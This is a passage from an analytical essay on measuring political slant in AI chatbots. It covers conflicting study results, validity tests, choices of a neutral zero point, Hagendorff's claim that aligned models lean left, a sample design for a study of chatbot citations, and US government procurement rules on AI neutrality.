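OpenAI has the least favourable figure in every column, and Google has the best in all but one. The public, an AI model, AI stand-ins for experts, and journalists produced these figures, so their agreement is some evidence that the difference between the two companies is real. It doesn't establish how large the difference is, or how far either company is from neutral. In the replication of the Post's test, GPT-5.5 always gave more left-only answers than Claude, but its share of such answers fell from 80% to 15.8%.

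The Swedish result complicates even the ranking of models, because GPT stood out in that study for its neutral texts. The Chalmers researchers used a different language, different issues and longer texts, any of which could explain the difference. DeepSeek's position also changed. Its models were indistinguishable from neutral in the Stanford study, but 70% of V4 Pro's answers to the Post were left-only. Nobody can tell whether the model changed or only the measure did without running both tests on the same version.

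Grok's results vary most between methods. The public saw it as left-leaning in 2025, Claude graded it as even-handed, and NewsBench's judges found that its failures leaned right. According to The Decoder, Grok gave the Post more left-only than right-only answers, but took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, matching Elon Musk's. A model whose slant differs by subject has no single position for a test to find, and its score depends heavily on how many questions cover each subject.

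## What would a defensible measure require?

A defensible measure of slant needs a definition of slant, a justified zero point and evidence that the score tracks slant rather than something else. In *Measurement Validity*, Adcock and Collier (2001) urge political scientists to keep disputes about concepts separate from problems of measurement. More data can't settle what neutrality means, but it can help with a measurement problem, such as when two people agree on the meaning but get different scores because they hired different judges.

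### From a definition to a tested score

Li and colleagues propose a protocol that begins with a written definition, a list of things the score should not reflect (such as topic, style or length), and example texts that should clearly score high, low or in between. For a chatbot, the definition also has to specify a population. The claim "ChatGPT leans left" omits the version, users, country and subjects. A testable claim would be that a particular version of ChatGPT recommends Democrats' positions more often than Republicans' when American adults ask it about bills before Congress.

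The prompts should be a sample of real users' political questions, and researchers who can't get those need to check that their substitutes are realistic. Each topic's weight in the score should also match its share of users' questions. Suppose a chatbot scores −1 on abortion and 0 on everything else, and abortion makes up 2% of users' political questions but 10% of the test. The average score is −0.1 over the test prompts but −0.02 over users' questions, and only the second figure describes what users typically encounter.

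To test reliability, researchers vary things that should not matter, such as the phrasing of a prompt or the judge model, and check whether the scores change. Li and colleagues recommend an intraclass correlation for absolute agreement, which, unlike Pearson's correlation, falls if rephrasing the prompts shifts every score to the left. By their rule of thumb, 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent. But a score can be stable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Their own score for gratitude in online comments reached 0.85 across eight versions of the procedure, even though topic features explained most of its variation.

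Convergent validity requires a second measure based on different evidence, such as blind ratings by a politically mixed panel. Random errors in either measure limit how closely the two can agree. The highest correlation to expect is

√(reliability of the score × reliability of the panel)

With reliabilities of 0.81 and 0.64, the limit is 0.72, so an observed correlation of 0.65 would be better than it looks.

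For discriminant validity, Li and colleagues first try to predict the score from topic, length and style. If that works well, the score may be little more than a measure of those features. They then test whether the score adds anything to them:

human label = *a* + *b* × score + effects of topic, length and style + error

If *b* is clearly above zero, the score contains information that the other features lack. The gratitude score narrowly passed this test. Adding it raised the chance of ranking a grateful comment above an ungrateful one from 96.6% to 98.3%.

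Another useful check is to apply the measure to material with no political slant. If a chatbot answers questions about baking with recipes from The New York Times, a measure based on outlet ratings will score those recipes as left-leaning. The measure should also detect slant when it is present. To test this, a researcher can instruct a chatbot to favour one side, then the other, and see whether the score moves by similar amounts in both directions. Rozado's phrase counts did poorly on a version of this check, since they separated LeftwingGPT from the other models much more clearly than they separated RightwingGPT.

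The last test is whether a score from one set of questions predicts how the chatbot behaves on new questions and in other tasks. Scores from Barmettler's Swiss questionnaire did not predict behavior on referendums.

Few studies do all of this. Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed computational measures of social concepts. Eleven fully demonstrated reliability, but only one demonstrated convergent validity, one predictive validity, and none discriminant validity. The sample is small and covers social concepts in general, not just political slant. Li and colleagues have not yet run their protocol from start to finish on a new dataset.

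### Four candidates for the zero point

The choice of zero point matters most when the evidence favours one party's claim. Scientists attribute essentially all recent global warming to human activity, and Democrats are more likely than Republicans to accept this. Suppose the median American voter would attribute 60% of the warming to people (an invented figure). Asked for the human share, chatbot A answers "about 100%" and chatbot B answers "about 60%".

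| Zero point | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 40 points towards the Democrats | Neutral |
| Balance of expert opinion | Neutral | 40 points towards the Republicans |
| Factual accuracy | Correct | Wrong |
| Equal treatment of mirrored requests | Depends on a pair of answers | Depends on a pair of answers |

In the mirrored test, one user asks a chatbot for an essay arguing that humans caused global warming, and another asks for an essay arguing that natural causes did. If the chatbot writes both but adds a note to the second saying that the evidence contradicts it, it fails the test because it has treated the users unequally. It could pass by leaving out the note, but that would make it less accurate.

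Testing a chatbot with mirrored requests doesn't require anyone to locate the political centre, so the same method works in any country. But somebody still has to decide which requests mirror each other. The method would also miss a chatbot that writes equally good essays for both sides but volunteers left-wing opinions whenever a user asks a neutral question.

A zero point based on voters has a democratic justification. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that the public should shape a chatbot's default worldview, because otherwise governments or a few technology executives will. His surveys average people's judgements of answers, which is close but not identical to a median-voter standard. One objection is that this standard would treat a widespread factual error as neutral. Another is that there may be no single median voter, since someone in the middle on taxes can be far from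 the middle on immigration. Hall also notes that neutrality favours the status quo and can suppress new ideas.

Experts are a better guide to facts than voters are, but their authority doesn't extend to values. Economists can estimate how much a carbon tax would cut emissions and raise fuel prices, but they can't determine how much a family should pay to protect people who are not yet born. If most climate scientists supported the tax, setting the zero point of a slant scale at their average opinion would treat a policy preference as neutral. Hall also warns against letting experts alone decide what counts as evidence or truth.

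*Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* (2026) rejects the idea of a true neutral centre and defines neutrality as accurate information and transparent sources. This definition suits the warming question, but a chatbot could meet it and still mention only the facts that help one party. A defensible measure therefore has to test for accuracy and, separately, for one-sided selection of facts.

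The most defensible measure would probably use different zero points for different parts of a question. The zero point should be accuracy for claims about what has happened or what a policy would do, and equal treatment for disagreements about what matters. Hall similarly wants chatbots to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming and to set out the competing views when the evidence is mixed or the question depends on values.

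The political argument then becomes about which questions belong in which category. Hall calls this decision "enormously difficult" and asks developers to be open about how they make it. A politically mixed group could classify the questions before the test, and the researcher could repeat the analysis with the disputed ones reclassified. It would also help to include both false claims popular on the left and false claims popular on the right, because a chatbot that corrects only one side's errors is slanted even if every correction is right.

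### Must an aligned model lean left?

Even with a good definition, perfect neutrality may be impossible, because no choice of terms, order of arguments or selection of facts will seem neutral to everyone.

Some replies can be ranked by slant even when people disagree about where the centre is. Suppose reasonable people place it anywhere from −0.5 to +0.5. A reply at −0.6 is then closer to neutral than one at −1.5, wherever in that range the centre lies, but replies at −0.2 and +0.3 can't be ranked without choosing a centre. A developer can therefore approximate neutrality by moving replies into the disputed range, and researchers can check this without agreeing on an exact centre. They do have to agree on the range, and a party could try to shift it by taking more extreme positions.

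Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, accepts that neutrality might be approximated but argues that developers shouldn't want it. Alignment, in the sense he uses, means training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest. He argues that a harmless and honest model must lean left, for two reasons:

- Training against harm, hate speech and discrimination builds in values that are central to progressive politics. Developers' guidelines give no comparable place to loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.
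- An honest model follows the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right are more likely to reject. Hagendorff cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues that found that making models more truthful also made them lean further left.

He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are in effect arguing against alignment.

The point about values supports a weaker conclusion than the one Hagendorff draws. It shows that current guidelines favour one side's priorities, but a developer could write different guidelines. Hagendorff acknowledges that a conservative might accept a model that is less "harmless" in what he calls the liberal sense, which implies that harm has other senses. Opponents of abortion, for example, think it harms someone, and an instruction to avoid harm doesn't settle whether they are right.

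Honesty can explain a model's political lean only on factual questions. Hall and his colleagues chose topics that depend on values, such as the death penalty, and people still saw most models as left-leaning. The same training in honesty would also move a model to the right on a question where the evidence supported a Republican claim.

Hagendorff also cites research that associates liberals with openness and reflective thinking, and left-wing governments with lower inequality, less militarisation and better public health. These findings are averages and correlations, and some may have other causes. They also don't show that the left-wing answer to a particular question is correct. Treating less militarisation as a benefit assumes a political value.

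Differences between companies' models also weaken the claim that the lean is inevitable. In The Washington Post's test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments far more often than Gemini did. Both companies train their models to be helpful and safe, so such training leaves much room for choice. Hagendorff could reply that any aligned model would still have some lean, but that is much harder to test. He also concedes that many studies of political bias have poor methods, yet thinks the number of studies shows the lean exists. That number is less persuasive if the studies share weaknesses.

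He does identify a real measurement problem, since an accurate chatbot can score to the left of the median voter. Scoring factual and value questions separately would help. If a chatbot leaned only on factual questions, and the lean disappeared when the zero point was set by experts' views instead of the median voter's, honesty could explain it. A lean on value questions would need another explanation.

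### Testing a claim about sources

Suppose a researcher wants to test the claim that a chatbot favours left-leaning sources. To favour something is to choose it over alternatives, so the chatbot's citations should be compared with the articles it could have cited. A study could work as follows:

1. Collect 500 political questions from real users, half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Put each to the chatbot and to an ordinary search engine on the same day, from the same place and with new accounts.
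2. Build a supply baseline. For each question, people who haven't seen the chatbot's answer search news archives and draw a random sample of relevant articles.
3. Record the pages that the chatbot opens as well as those it cites. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* reports that ChatGPT often used Wikipedia during searches but rarely cited it.
4. Remove outlets' names from a random sample of the cited articles and the supply. Have two Democrats, two independents and two Republicans label each article left, centre or right, without knowing which articles the chatbot cited. Other readers check whether the answer relies on the article or rebuts it.
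5. Score all the articles with two outlet references that use different evidence, such as AllSides' labels and DomainDemo's audience scores, with the cut-offs fixed beforehand.
6. Before collecting any data, publish the rule for reaching a verdict.

A suitable score is the net left share, the percentage of left-leaning articles minus the percentage of right-leaning ones. The researcher could compare the chatbot's net left share with that of the supply, using a threshold of five percentage points. The chatbot would count as favouring the left only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference were above five for the panel and for both outlet references. If all three intervals were between −5 and +5, the chatbot would count as having no meaningful preference. Any other result would be inconclusive. The threshold is a judgement about how much slant matters, so the researcher should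 choose it before seeing the results.

Suppose the results are as follows (all figures are invented).

| Reference | Chatbot | Supply | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 22 | 10 | 12 | 7 to 17 |
| Outlet reference A | 30 | 10 | 20 | 16 to 24 |
| Outlet reference B | 14 | 8 | 6 | 2 to 10 |

The study is inconclusive under the rule because the interval for reference B starts at 2. The researcher can still report that the chatbot's citations were to the left of the supply on all three references. The estimated gap ranges from 6 to 20 points across the references, a wider spread than any of the confidence intervals. Adding questions would narrow the intervals but not reduce the disagreement between references, so reporting only one row would make the result look much more certain than it is.

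Without the supply baseline, the chatbot would seem to lean left by 14 to 30 points, of which 8 to 10 are already present in the available articles. Comparing the chatbot with this baseline also offers some protection against a misplaced centre, because an error in a reference's zero point affects both columns.

The researcher also has to account for unrated articles. Suppose reference A covers 95% of the chatbot's citations and 90% of the supply, and the table's net left shares count only the rated articles. The unrated articles could all lean right or all lean left, so the net left share of all the articles lies between 23.5 and 33.5 for the chatbot and between −1 and 19 for the supply. The difference could therefore be anything from 4.5 to 34.5 points, before sampling error. Since 4.5 is below the five-point margin, the panel should read a sample of the unrated articles too.

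Confidence intervals should use the question, not the link, as the unit of analysis. Ten links in one answer come from the same search and are likely to resemble one another, so they provide less information than ten links from separate answers.

A positive result would show that the system selects articles to the left of those available. It wouldn't show that the available articles are balanced, or that the language model is responsible. Comparing the pages the chatbot opened with those it cited would help separate the effect of the search from that of the final choice. Comparing the cited pages with ordinary search results would show what changes for someone who switches to the chatbot.

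### Different uses need different evidence

A developer comparing two versions of one model needs less than this. If a judge model scores every answer 0.3 points too far to the left, the error cancels when the developer subtracts one version's score from the other's. The prompts and the judge have to stay the same, and the judge's error must not depend on anything that changed between the versions, such as answer length.

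Ranking different companies' models is harder, because their writing styles differ more and a judge may respond to style. Certifying that a model is neutral is harder still, because a constant error of 0.3 could decide the result. The certifier therefore has to justify the zero point as well as the margin around it.

The US government's requirements are closer to certification, but they don't specify a measure. The president's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which covers accuracy and acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. The order sets no test or passing score, and it directs the budget office to "avoid over-prescription".

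A slant score alone could not establish a breach of every part of the neutrality principle. Developers may not "intentionally encode" partisan judgements, but a score measures only outputs. The principle also exempts judgements that the user asks for or can readily find out about, and vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as system prompts or evaluations. The order's only example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", so a test based on that example would look for slant in just one direction.

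Vought's December 2025 memo implementing the order repeats the principle without that example. It requires agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, resources for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also request other information, including bias evaluations. The memo gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of a method, but doesn't require it. It also acknowledges that needs differ, since truth-seeking probably matters more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

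The Energy Department's instructions for implementing Vought's memo, issued in May 2026, are more specific. A model must not systematically favour or disfavour any party, ideology or viewpoint "in its default behavior". Contractors have to test for bias, using prompt pairs and ambiguous questions "where feasible", and check compliance every year. The department can withhold payment if a contractor doesn't fix a violation. Its contracting staff should set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, but for bias the instructions call only for testing and a plan to reduce it. Two contractors could therefore use different prompts, judges and pass marks, and both report that their models are neutral.

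In January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that ordered officials to establish "benchmarks for model objectivity" within 90 days. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's October 20 procurement guidance instead offers adaptable templates, which staff can use to select transparency requirements, tell vendors which documents to submit and write the contract terms. The article mentions no benchmark or passing score.

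The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has moved away from a neutrality standard. A draft clause from June 2026, quoted by the law firm Venable (2026), would have required "a neutral, nonpartisan tool" and regular checks against "verified factual sources". Such checks could catch false statements but not preferences on questions of values. According to Will, the final clause drops the ban on embedding partisan judgements and requires "reasonable efforts" to make models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The clause lets the government run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and choose any further criteria.

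The final clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs. It sets no measure for this either, but a contractor only needs to compare the model before and after the change, which doesn't require an agreed zero point.
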